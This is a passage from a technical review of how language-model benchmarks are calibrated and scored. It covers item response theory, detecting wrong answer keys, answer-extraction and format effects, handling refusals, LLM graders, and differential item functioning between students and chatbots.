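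Early scores on a screened test are therefore hard to interpret. The leading models of early 2025 did badly on Humanity's Last Exam partly because its makers had removed the questions such models could answer. A later model can score higher because it knows more or only because it fails on different questions. This unfairness decreases as new models replace those used for screening, although it may persist among models closely derived from them. Before comparing two models on such a test, a tester should check whether either of them, or a closely related model, was used to screen the questions.

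### Using models' answers to find wrong keys

Calibration on models starts from a table of right and wrong answers like the one for students, with a row for each model. Testers can use it to look for faulty items as well as to estimate ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, do this with a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit, d, to the three-parameter model:

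P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The upper limit is the chance that an extremely able test-taker gives the keyed answer. Psychometricians introduced it because strong students sometimes slip. For a benchmark item, a low upper limit can instead indicate a wrong key, because better models are more likely to find the true answer and so less likely to match the wrong one. The table gives the chance of matching the key on an item with four options, with a set to 2, b to 0 and c to 0.25.

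| Ability of the model | Sound key (d = 1) | Wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Strong models help to tell whether a question's answer key is sound or wrong, but weak models don't because they guess. If the key is sound, the chance that three independent models of ability 2 are all marked wrong is about two in a million. If the key is wrong, the chance is 99%.

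Land and Bikel first let the software estimate d freely, but this ranked the items poorly. Of the 19,164 estimates, 12,357 were practically 1 and 151 were practically 0, which left little to rank items by within each group. They therefore fitted each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second curve fit the answers.

The study used answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 items the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys, excluding items where the best answer was a matter of opinion. Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% were either wrong or matters of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

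The 95% figure depends on a language model's judgment. Reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, both the method and the judge will count a correct key as wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that does not rule out errors that all strong models share. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 was right about many of the faults but sometimes endorsed a key that was a matter of opinion.

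Most of the suspicious items also came from four of the seven benchmarks, which show two or more replies to a prompt and ask which is better. The other three, GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems, ask factual multiple-choice questions. They contributed only 32 of the 874 flagged items, six of them from GPQA Diamond's 165. This suggests that careful expert checking works, although Land and Bikel assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct when they calculated their precision. Copied questions did worse. JudgeBench, one of the comparison tests, takes the questions in its knowledge section from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14% of those that entered the analysis. Makers of new benchmarks often reuse old questions without rechecking the answers.

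Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as candidates for human review, because models' answers alone cannot show whether the key is wrong or strong models are making the same mistake. On the relativity inventory, for example, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer about the drone in all 30 runs because it misread the drawing. If most strong models misread it in the same way, the method would flag the item even though its key is correct.

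### Why the IRT ranking can differ from the accuracy ranking

Average accuracy counts every item equally. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) argue that items that separate strong models from weak ones deserve more weight. The two-parameter IRT model weights items this way automatically. When models answer the same items, ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by a score that weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

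Suppose a test has four items with discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Model A answers only the first two correctly, so its score weighted by discrimination is 4. Model B answers one of those and both of the others correctly, for a weighted score of 3. B has the higher accuracy, 75% against 50%, but IRT ranks A higher. Items with the same discrimination count equally in this ranking, however difficult they are. If all discriminations are equal, as in the Rasch model, the two rankings agree.

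Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, saw the effect in real data. On MMLU's questions about high school government and politics, models with similar average scores had different estimated abilities and fell into separate bands, one made up mostly of descendants of models from the French company Mistral. When the researchers weighted the scores by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve. They warn that this merging follows from how IRT estimates ability and doesn't show that the families answer alike.

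Weighting can also discard much of a test. In high school mathematics, 121 of MMLU's 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, so they did not affect a model's ability estimate. Some of them may be faulty. Others may cover mathematics that models learn separately from the rest, and Adams and Wieman warn against deleting items of this kind. The weights also depend on which models the researchers included. An IRT ranking is therefore better for judging which model is stronger on what most of the items have in common, while accuracy is easier to defend if experts chose the items to represent a field.

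### MMLU-Pro in the OpenEval archive

Researchers can carry out such checks only if they have item-level data, meaning every model's response and score on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should routinely publish these data and presents an archive, OpenEval, with 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The archive stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, along with the model's settings, response and score. Testers already produce these data when they run a benchmark, so publishing them requires no new runs, though someone has to convert and check them.

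MMLU-Pro's makers added distractors and had experts review the items, to make a harder and cleaner test than MMLU. The archive's builders checked both aims with the classical statistics from student testing. They used the answers of 72 models released after June 2024 to 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, and of 66 models from before November 2023 to 567 MMLU items. A substantial share of the MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the newer models. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of items with low discrimination, so it does seem cleaner, but some of its items discriminated poorly despite the expert review. Different models took the two tests, which could explain part of the difference, although MMLU-Pro kept its advantage at most levels of difficulty.

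The builders also looked for the factors behind the answers. The four main factors cut across subjects, and two physics items could belong to quite different factors. GPT-5 proposed names for the factors from their most typical items, and the researchers revised them:

- formal, quantitative reasoning in several steps;
- recall of facts, with simple reasoning;
- understanding and explaining concepts;
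- applying knowledge to cases.

The researchers checked the factors against other tests. Scores on items typical of the first factor correlated more strongly with scores on GPQA and a set of olympiad mathematics problems than scores for recall and concepts did. The factor names are still interpretations, and the researchers call the evidence descriptive. If they are right, a higher MMLU-Pro score may reflect better multi-step reasoning more than greater knowledge of the subjects. MMLU-Pro's makers consider this a success because they wanted to test reasoning. It is a drawback for a tester who wants to compare knowledge, and the subject labels on the items do not reveal it.

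### Too few independent models

The main objection to calibrating tests on models is that there are too few models. Wang and Bao had answers from 2,802 students to the 30 items of the Force Concept Inventory, while benchmarks usually have thousands of items and answers from at most a few hundred models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an IRT model with extra item parameters to the answers of only 12 models on 11 benchmarks.

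If half of the test-takers answer an item correctly, the standard error of that share is about 1 percentage point with 2,802 independent students, 5 points with 114 models and 9 points with 30. Estimates of discrimination need even more data. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the errors in the item estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models.

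Related models make matters worse. If 100 models descend from five base models, and the descendants of each always give the same answer to an item, the tester has only five independent answers, and the standard error is 22 points. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, but they acknowledge that their 114 models still amount to fewer independent ones. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated runs do not create new respondents, so a hundred runs of GPT-5.2 on the drone item would not show how other models handle it.

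In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four common ways of fitting item response theory (IRT) models under 18,000 conditions. They generated artificial answers using item properties and spreads of ability from six real benchmarks, so they knew the true values. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when the language models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), 30 language models were too few to recover item properties well.

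In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 192 models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. An item that happens to divide a small group of models perfectly has no finite estimate of discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits better. The researchers therefore used a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, which pulls such estimates toward ordinary values. To check the result, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On two of the benchmarks, 28% and 38% remained without priors, and 68% and 76% with them. Even with priors, the items that look best in one group of models discriminate noticeably less well in another.

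They also found that adding a guessing floor or an upper limit rarely improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. This is consistent with Land and Bikel, who use the upper limit to find the few items with bad answer keys. The simpler model may be enough for describing a whole benchmark.

Takayama and Shimizu get more information out of each model by recording the probability it gives the correct option, such as 0.6, instead of just "right" or "wrong". Only some systems report these probabilities. In the paper's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulations assumed that the probability of the correct option equals the model's chance of answering correctly, and this did not hold in real data. A model that always gives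 the correct option a probability of 0.6 and picks its most likely option will answer every question correctly, but its average probability is 0.6. For 22 models with both kinds of record, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Many reasoning models do not offer usable probabilities because they write out intermediate steps before answering.

Qu and colleagues address the computing problem with a method that ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative on data from 2,211 models. A standard program, mirt, produced no result on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The new method makes large analyses practical, but it does not make related models more independent. *Model or Scaffold?* uses a check that Jiang and colleagues recommend, which generates artificial answers from the fitted statistical model, fits the model again to those answers,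 and tests whether this recovers the original values. The check reveals when there are too few language models. It may still be too optimistic if the simulated language models answer independently, because related real models do not.

Some uses need precise estimates more than others. Land and Bikel's search for wrong answer keys holds up fairly well with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. People then review the list, so a false alarm wastes only the reviewers' time. Adaptive testing, which chooses each model's next item according to its earlier answers, depends much more on precise estimates. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a replacement for fixed benchmarks, and it saves a great deal of computation. But two models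 then answer different items, so errors in the items' estimated difficulty become errors in the comparison between the models.

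## What counts as the model's answer: a letter, an explanation or a free response

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter and the tester compares it with the answer key. Balepur and colleagues doubt that this letter shows what the model knows. They argue that choosing from a list and producing an answer are separate skills, and that language models are often inconsistent between the two.

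Balepur and colleagues also think multiple choice fits badly with how people use models. They count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as multiple choice, but estimate that only about 7% of users' requests to ChatGPT ask it to evaluate or compare something. That is a good reason not to rank models for general use by such tests. It matters less for a knowledge test, because a format that users rarely choose can still be a reasonable way to test what a model knows about cells. The more serious problem there is that a model can choose the right letter without having the knowledge.

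A model can choose the correct option by elimination. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes an experiment limited to items that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. Even on these, models sometimes treated other options as partly correct. A model could therefore choose random movement in the ADP item while still treating the claim that electronegativity helps as partly correct. Faulty reasoning can also lead to the correct option, as it did when chatbots misread pictures in the relativity inventory. A model can also pick up cues in the wording of the options.

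### Answering without the question

The simplest way to check whether the options give away the answer is to hide the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions left out of the training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options should have made guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the researchers suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell from the correct answer.

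This shows that software can learn differences between right and wrong options, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options, and a model that can also read the question may not need these cues.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. The models had no special training for this, but all of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The researchers then read 180 explanations written by three of the models. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying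 pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model then answered correctly, and in 9% where it answered wrongly. A model that can work out from four objects that the question is about heat, and then answer it, has shown some knowledge of the subject. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the items in training, although no guessed question matched the original exactly.

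A high score from the options alone is therefore a reason to inspect the items, not an amount to subtract from the score on the full items. *BenchMarker* (2026) supports this reading. It tested 10 models on the full items and found that items with shortcuts were not consistently easier after correcting for the models' ability to succeed without the stem. Items that broke two or more item-writing rules were harder.

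Cues can also come from the prompt. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions from random words, each with four random options, so models should get 25% right. Their prompts began with five solved examples, and in the altered versions they moved the correct option to the same place in the examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. The researchers then replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, which software matched to the most similar option. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, although some models stayed near 50%.

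### Four ways to read an answer

Even when a model knows the answer, the tester still has to find it in the output. Suppose the ADP item lists its options as A (the enzyme grabs the molecule), B (electronegativity), C (the cell pumps it) and D (random movement, the key). Three invented replies show where answer extraction goes wrong:

- Changed answer: "The answer is C. No, nothing steers a molecule this small, so the answer is D."
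- Two letters: "A and D both describe part of what happens."
- Refusal: "I cannot answer this. A diagram of the cell would help."

In the oldest of the four methods in common use, the model doesn't write a reply. The tester sends the item followed by a cue such as "Answer:" and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as the next token. This always produces an answer but leaves no room for reasoning. Nowak and colleagues cite evidence that these probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and often disagree with the answers that models write out in full. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a correction that measures how much the question changes the probability of each option.

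In pattern matching, software searches the model's written reply for a phrase such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it tries looser patterns, such as the first standalone capital letter from A to D. If every pattern fails, some standard procedures choose an option at random.

A third method is to require a structured output, such as a short JSON record (a standard format of named fields) with one field for the letter. The tester can ask the model for this format or enforce it with software that removes every token that would break the format before the next token is chosen. The order of the fields matters, because if the letter comes before the reasoning, the reasoning cannot change it.

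Finally, a second model can extract the answer. It receives the item and the reply, and outputs the letter given as the final answer, or "none" if there isn't one. *xFinder* (2024) introduced small models trained only for this task. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, extracted about 97% of the answers in its test set correctly.

The table shows what each method would record for the three replies. The letter-probability entries are for a model that would have written that reply if allowed to.

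| Method | Changed answer | Two letters | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | Probably C, the first inclination | A or D, whichever is slightly more probable | The most probable letter, although the model would have given none |
| Pattern matching (first match) | C | A | A, from "A diagram" |
| Enforced format, reasoning before letter | D | A or D | Some letter, unless the format allows "none" |
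| Second model as reader | D | "None", unless the reader picks one | "None", unless the reader solves the item itself |

If the pattern took the last match instead of the first, it would score the changed answer correctly. But it would also mark the reply with two letters as right, because D comes last. No pattern handles every case, so the tester has to decide what should count before seeing the scores.

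### What a required format costs

A strict format makes extraction easy but can lower the score. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that accuracy for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano fell by 59 points when software forced it to answer in XML, a structured format. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra, instead of doing the calculation. With the same prompt and enforcement, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% and the previous version, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. A tester who ran only the XML version would conclude that the newer model knew far less. GPT-5.4 nano stayed near its normal score with JSON, and the losses from required formats nearly disappeared when models could reason first.

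*Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the model reasons in ordinary language and software enforces the format of only the final answer. On a simple letter puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B got 91.6% with an enforced JSON answer and 86.8% with a plain-text answer, after the same reasoning. For a multiple-choice test, the equivalent is to let each model write freely and then require the letter on one line or in one field.

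### How large the reading errors are

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with human readings of 1,000 model outputs. Methods based on probabilities or text patterns often underestimated how well the models had answered. Models used to read the replies made systematic mistakes. Some overlooked conflicting answers in a reply, and some solved the item instead of reporting the reply's answer. Solving the item does the most damage to a comparison of knowledge, because the reader model's knowledge then raises the tested model's score.

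Later work found that the rule for extracting an answer from a reply can change a model's score by tens of percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to a single saved set of Qwen3-8B's replies to 1,319 grade-school math problems. The model scored 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a larger gap in cybersecurity, where one model scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it.

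An error that affected every model equally would do little harm to a comparison. If a fraction of replies is unreadable and the tester scores them as wrong, then, as long as unreadable replies are no more or less likely to be right than the others,

observed score = true score × (1 − unreadable fraction)

Suppose model X answers 70% of items correctly and model Y answers 75%, but unreadable replies are marked wrong. If 12% of each model's replies are unreadable, they score 61.6% and 66.0%, and Y still leads. If 1% of X's replies and 12% of Y's are unreadable, the scores are 69.3% and 66.0%, and the order reverses. Adding more items makes the wrong order look more certain, because the error always goes in the same direction.

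Pattern matching often fails on a much larger share of one model's replies than another's. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA it could not extract an answer from 3.6% of replies by Google's Gemma-3 27B, 25.2% by Meta's Llama-3 8B and 21.2% by Apertus 70B. If Gemma and Llama each answered half of the questions correctly and unread replies were marked wrong, they would score about 48% and 37%. A matching rule that works on one test may also fail on another. For the same Llama model, the failure rate was only 0.1% on the harder of two ARC sets.

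*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on linguistics olympiad problems with an automatic scorer that compared answers by position, so one missing line could make it mark a whole set of right answers wrong. Light cleaning of the output raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, while runs that were already clean kept their scores. A model with clean output and a score of 70 would therefore have ranked above Claude Opus before the cleaning and below it afterward.

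Combining methods reduces the problem. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to read the replies and pattern matching when it returned no answer. This produced a valid score for 101,977 of 102,048 replies. That figure counts every reply from which the software obtained an answer, whether or not it read the reply correctly.

### Blanks and refusals

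An unreadable reply may be a refusal, an empty reply, an answer in an unexpected form or a request that failed for technical reasons. Testers score these cases in different ways, and the choice can change which model scores higher. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them all as wrong because a licensing exam gives no credit for declining to answer. The chatbot study instead left unreadable replies out of the score, which made little difference because there were only 71 of them.

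Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can be badly misleading when there are many. In one of the cybersecurity tests, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. It scored 100% on the readable answers and 0.2% on all the questions.

The effect is also large in less extreme cases. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option items. Model X answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model Y refuses 20 and gets 64 of the other 80 right. If refusals count as wrong, X leads by 70% to 64%. If the tester leaves them out, Y leads by 80% to 70%. If Y had guessed at random on the 20 items, it would have gotten five more right on average, for a score of 69%, nearly the same as X's.

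Balepur and colleagues suggest borrowing negative marking from school exams. The usual penalty on a four-option item is a third of a point for each wrong answer, so random guessing gains nothing on average. Under this rule, X gets 60 points and Y about 58.7. The penalty rewards knowing when not to answer, but it is fair only if the prompt tells both models about it.

For a claim about knowledge, the easiest score to defend is one that counts refusals and blanks as wrong, with their number reported for each model. The tester can also ask for a best guess on the refused items and report that score separately, as JMed48k did in a supplementary check. Technical failures may provide no information about the model, so the tester can reasonably repeat those requests until they succeed, as long as this is done for every model and no request is repeated because of what the reply said.

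### Checking a sample by hand

The only direct way to measure extraction errors is for a person to read some of the replies. For *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), researchers checked 200 randomly chosen replies and found that their software had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. Those three errors are compatible with a true error rate of roughly 0.5% to 4%. But the study covered 31 models, so the sample averaged only about six replies per model, too few to show whether errors were more common for some models than others.

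For a comparison of two models, the check should therefore sample each model separately:

1. Save every reply in full, so that nobody has to run the models again.
2. Draw at least 100 replies at random from each model, and draw extra ones from those scored as wrong or unreadable.
3. Hide the model's name, the key and the software's reading, and have a person write down the answer that each reply settles on, or "none".
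4. Compare these readings with the software's and calculate the error rate for each model from its random sample.
5. If the rates differ or the errors follow a pattern, correct the rule, apply it to all the saved replies from both models, and check a fresh sample.

Even if 100 checked replies contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, so confirming a lead of one or two points requires checking more replies.

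The extra replies scored as wrong are useful because a faulty scoring rule can produce a convincing but false result. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which a misleading hint seemed to cut the number of correct replies from 154 out of 400 to none. Every reply scored as wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the software treated as part of the answer. After the researchers removed the marker, all 800 replies were scored as correct.

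### Free responses

Better extraction identifies the model's chosen letter more accurately, but the model may still have chosen it by elimination or from cues. In their critique of multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues propose two other formats. One removes the options and asks, for example, "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", with "energy" as the reference answer. The other keeps the options but also scores the model's explanation. A poor explanation then reveals a gap in knowledge even if the choice is right, and a good one can earn partial credit even if the choice is wrong.

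Scoring free answers by exact match recreates the extraction problem. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, reports that its software marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key contained an underscore instead of spaces. The affected items were then given explicit options, and every model was rerun on them. Errors that the software classed as faulty reasoning fell from 168 to 77, but the chance of guessing those items correctly rose from zero to as much as 25%.

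Chandak and colleagues use answer matching, in which the model sees only the stem and writes a reply, and a second model decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. For the ADP item, the second model would have to accept "diffusion" as another way of saying random movement. Comparing two answers should be easier than judging a reply without a reference, and the researchers tested this on mathematics problems whose answers software can check by rule. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement with the software, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

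The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26 on how well a model's chosen letter predicts its free answer. This is a weakness of multiple choice only if the tester wants to know what a model can answer without seeing the options. People graded 800 replies to each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and the better answer-matching models agreed with a human grader about as often as two people agreed with each other.

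The change of format also moved several chat models up the rankings, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Gemma-3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. But many stems made sense only with their options, so the researchers kept only the items that had one clear answer without them. This removed more than half of the items and left a larger share of science and mathematics. Many concept inventories would lose items in the same way, and the result would be a new test without the distractors.

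### What happens to scores when the options go

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions with and without answer options. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 24 points. They conclude that much of a multiple-choice score comes from using the options rather than from medical knowledge.

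The drop probably overstates this, because they withheld the options from every question, including those that depend on them. One question, for example, asks for the true statement about a particular baby tooth. Without options, many statements would be true, and a grader with one reference answer would reject most of them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without, and the gap widened in all six pairs. They infer that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. A ceiling effect could also explain the wider gap, since the averages imply that the larger and smaller models scored about 87% and 77% with options, and 58% and 44% without. In logits, the scale of the Rasch model, the gap is about 0.7 with options and 0.5 without.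 The wider gap in points is therefore not clear evidence of a larger difference in knowledge.

### How far to trust the grader

Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader and tested no Claude models. The grader accepted all 3,892 replies that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian then reviewed 50 of its decisions, agreed with 49 and disagreed with none. These are good results, but the 50 covered at most five replies from any one model, too few to show whether the grader was more lenient toward some models than others.

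Grading becomes less reliable when a reply can be partly right. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models grade students' short science answers in five categories. As the answers became harder to grade, the models increasingly labeled both right and wrong ones "partially correct". Gemma-3-12B graded only 16.6% of the hardest fifth of one set correctly, but low figures are expected there because the researchers defined the hardest answers by how often these same models misgraded them. The shift toward "partially correct" is more informative, because a grader with this tendency would hide differences between two models being compared.

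Rubrics, which assign points to parts of an answer, introduce other errors. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o graded bar exam answers and gave 2.0 points for a question worth at most 1.25, because it had scored two parts of the answer together. The total came to 10.35 out of 10. Software can catch a score above the maximum, but the same mistake on a weaker answer would produce a score within the allowed range.

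Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, suggest checking a grader's consistency before comparing it with people. They have it grade the same answers using its original instructions and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The grader's scale should stay nearly the same across versions, and at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates should reflect real differences between answers. A grader can pass this test and still be consistently wrong, so its grades must also be compared with human grades.

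Free responses don't necessarily cost more to collect than multiple-choice answers. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice items, often solving the problem first and then working through the options when their answer was not among them. Free responses cost about the same or less in total, even including the matching model. Nananukul and Kejriwal's 12 models together cost about 2.0 cents per question with options and 0.7 cents without, but the set with options also included 500 questions with long abstracts. Human grading is the larger expense. Chandak and colleagues' graders spent more than a minute on each reply, so grading 100 replies from each of two models would take over three hours.

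Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would accept a vague reply or one that lists several answers. They suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, to identify models that need a closer look because they do well only when another model grades them.

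## Does an item measure the same thing in people and in models?

Reading a model's answers correctly gives an accurate score, but the score still needs a meaning. Kortemeyer and colleagues took that meaning from students when they set GPT-4o's results beside class averages. For Sühr and colleagues, that step is legitimate only if the test has measurement invariance, which they define with Meredith's formula from 1993:

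F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

For an item to measure the same thing in people and in models, test-takers with the same true level of knowledge ξ must have the same distribution F of answers X, whichever group g they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

There are weaker forms of invariance, which a simple model of a score makes clear:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the starting level, λ is the loading (how steeply the score rises with knowledge) and ε is random error. Strong invariance requires the same α and λ in both groups, while metric invariance requires only the same λ. Suppose each unit of knowledge adds one point in both groups, but students start from 2 points and models from 5, perhaps because models make better use of cues in the wording. Two models that score 12 and 15 then differ by three units of knowledge, as do two students with those scores. But if a model and a student both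 score 15, the student has three more units of knowledge. Metric invariance alone therefore supports comparisons within each group but not between them.

Even metric invariance can fail when models take human tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and the human factor structure did not fit their answers even where Cronbach's alpha looked good. Researchers have less evidence of this kind about knowledge tests, which they usually check one item at a time.

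### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between two groups in the chance of answering an item correctly when overall ability is equal. A gap in total scores is not DIF, because one group may know more. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for makers of conceptual tests, illustrates such a gap on a test without biased items.

Equal scores on an item do not rule out differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 100 students and 100 model runs answer an item, and 58 in each group get it right. The tester then groups the students and model runs by rest score, the number of other items each answered correctly.

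| Rest score | Students right | Students wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Higher | 18 | 2 | 53 | 27 |

At the lower rest-score level, 50% of the students and 25% of the models answer correctly. At the higher level, 90% of the students and 66% of the models do. The item is harder for models at both levels, but the overall percentages don't show this because most of the models have higher rest scores.

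The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of students who answer right and wrong, C and D are the corresponding numbers for models, and N is the total. The example gives 10.86 / 3.06, or about 3.5, so a student's odds of answering correctly are about 3.5 times those of a model of equal ability. A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a ratio below 1 means the item favors the models.

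Logistic regression fits an equation to all the answers instead:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the rest score, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a model. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, which testers call uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability. For example, if β₂ is 1.5 and β₃ is −0.1, models do better than students at a rest score of 10, equally well at 15 and worse at 20. The Mantel-Haenszel method could miss this item because the models' advantage at low scores and the students' advantage at high scores partly cancel out.

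Neither method shows that an item is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. If models misread an item's diagram, that does not make the item faulty when reading diagrams is part of what the test is meant to measure.

### Students and six chatbots on the same items

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both methods to two tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students took to prepare for their final exams. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took. Both tests include figures and formulas.

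The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They attached each test as a PDF in the chat interface and asked for a list of final answers. Each model took each test 20 times, giving 120 responses per test. The researchers counted skipped items as wrong, as they did for students, and compared the groups only where their abilities overlapped.

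Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test. To be flagged, an item needed a statistically significant group effect and a minimum improvement in the regression's fit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ten chemistry items, with explanations from two chemistry experts.

| Item | Students | Chatbots | What the experts thought mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3 | 86.5 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
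| 16 | 42.9 | 91.7 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4 | 97.9 | Applying conservation of matter to the whole system |
| 19 | 37.4 | 80.2 | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 5 | 92.1 | 80.2 | No explanation |
| 6 | 91.8 | 47.9 | Reading a particle diagram that omits the solvent |
| 7 | 96.8 | 66.7 | Matching labels to pictures of solutions |
| 14 | 82.7 | 45.8 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps |
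| 15 | 78.3 | 36.5 | Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies |
| 22 | 65.8 | 24.0 | No explanation |

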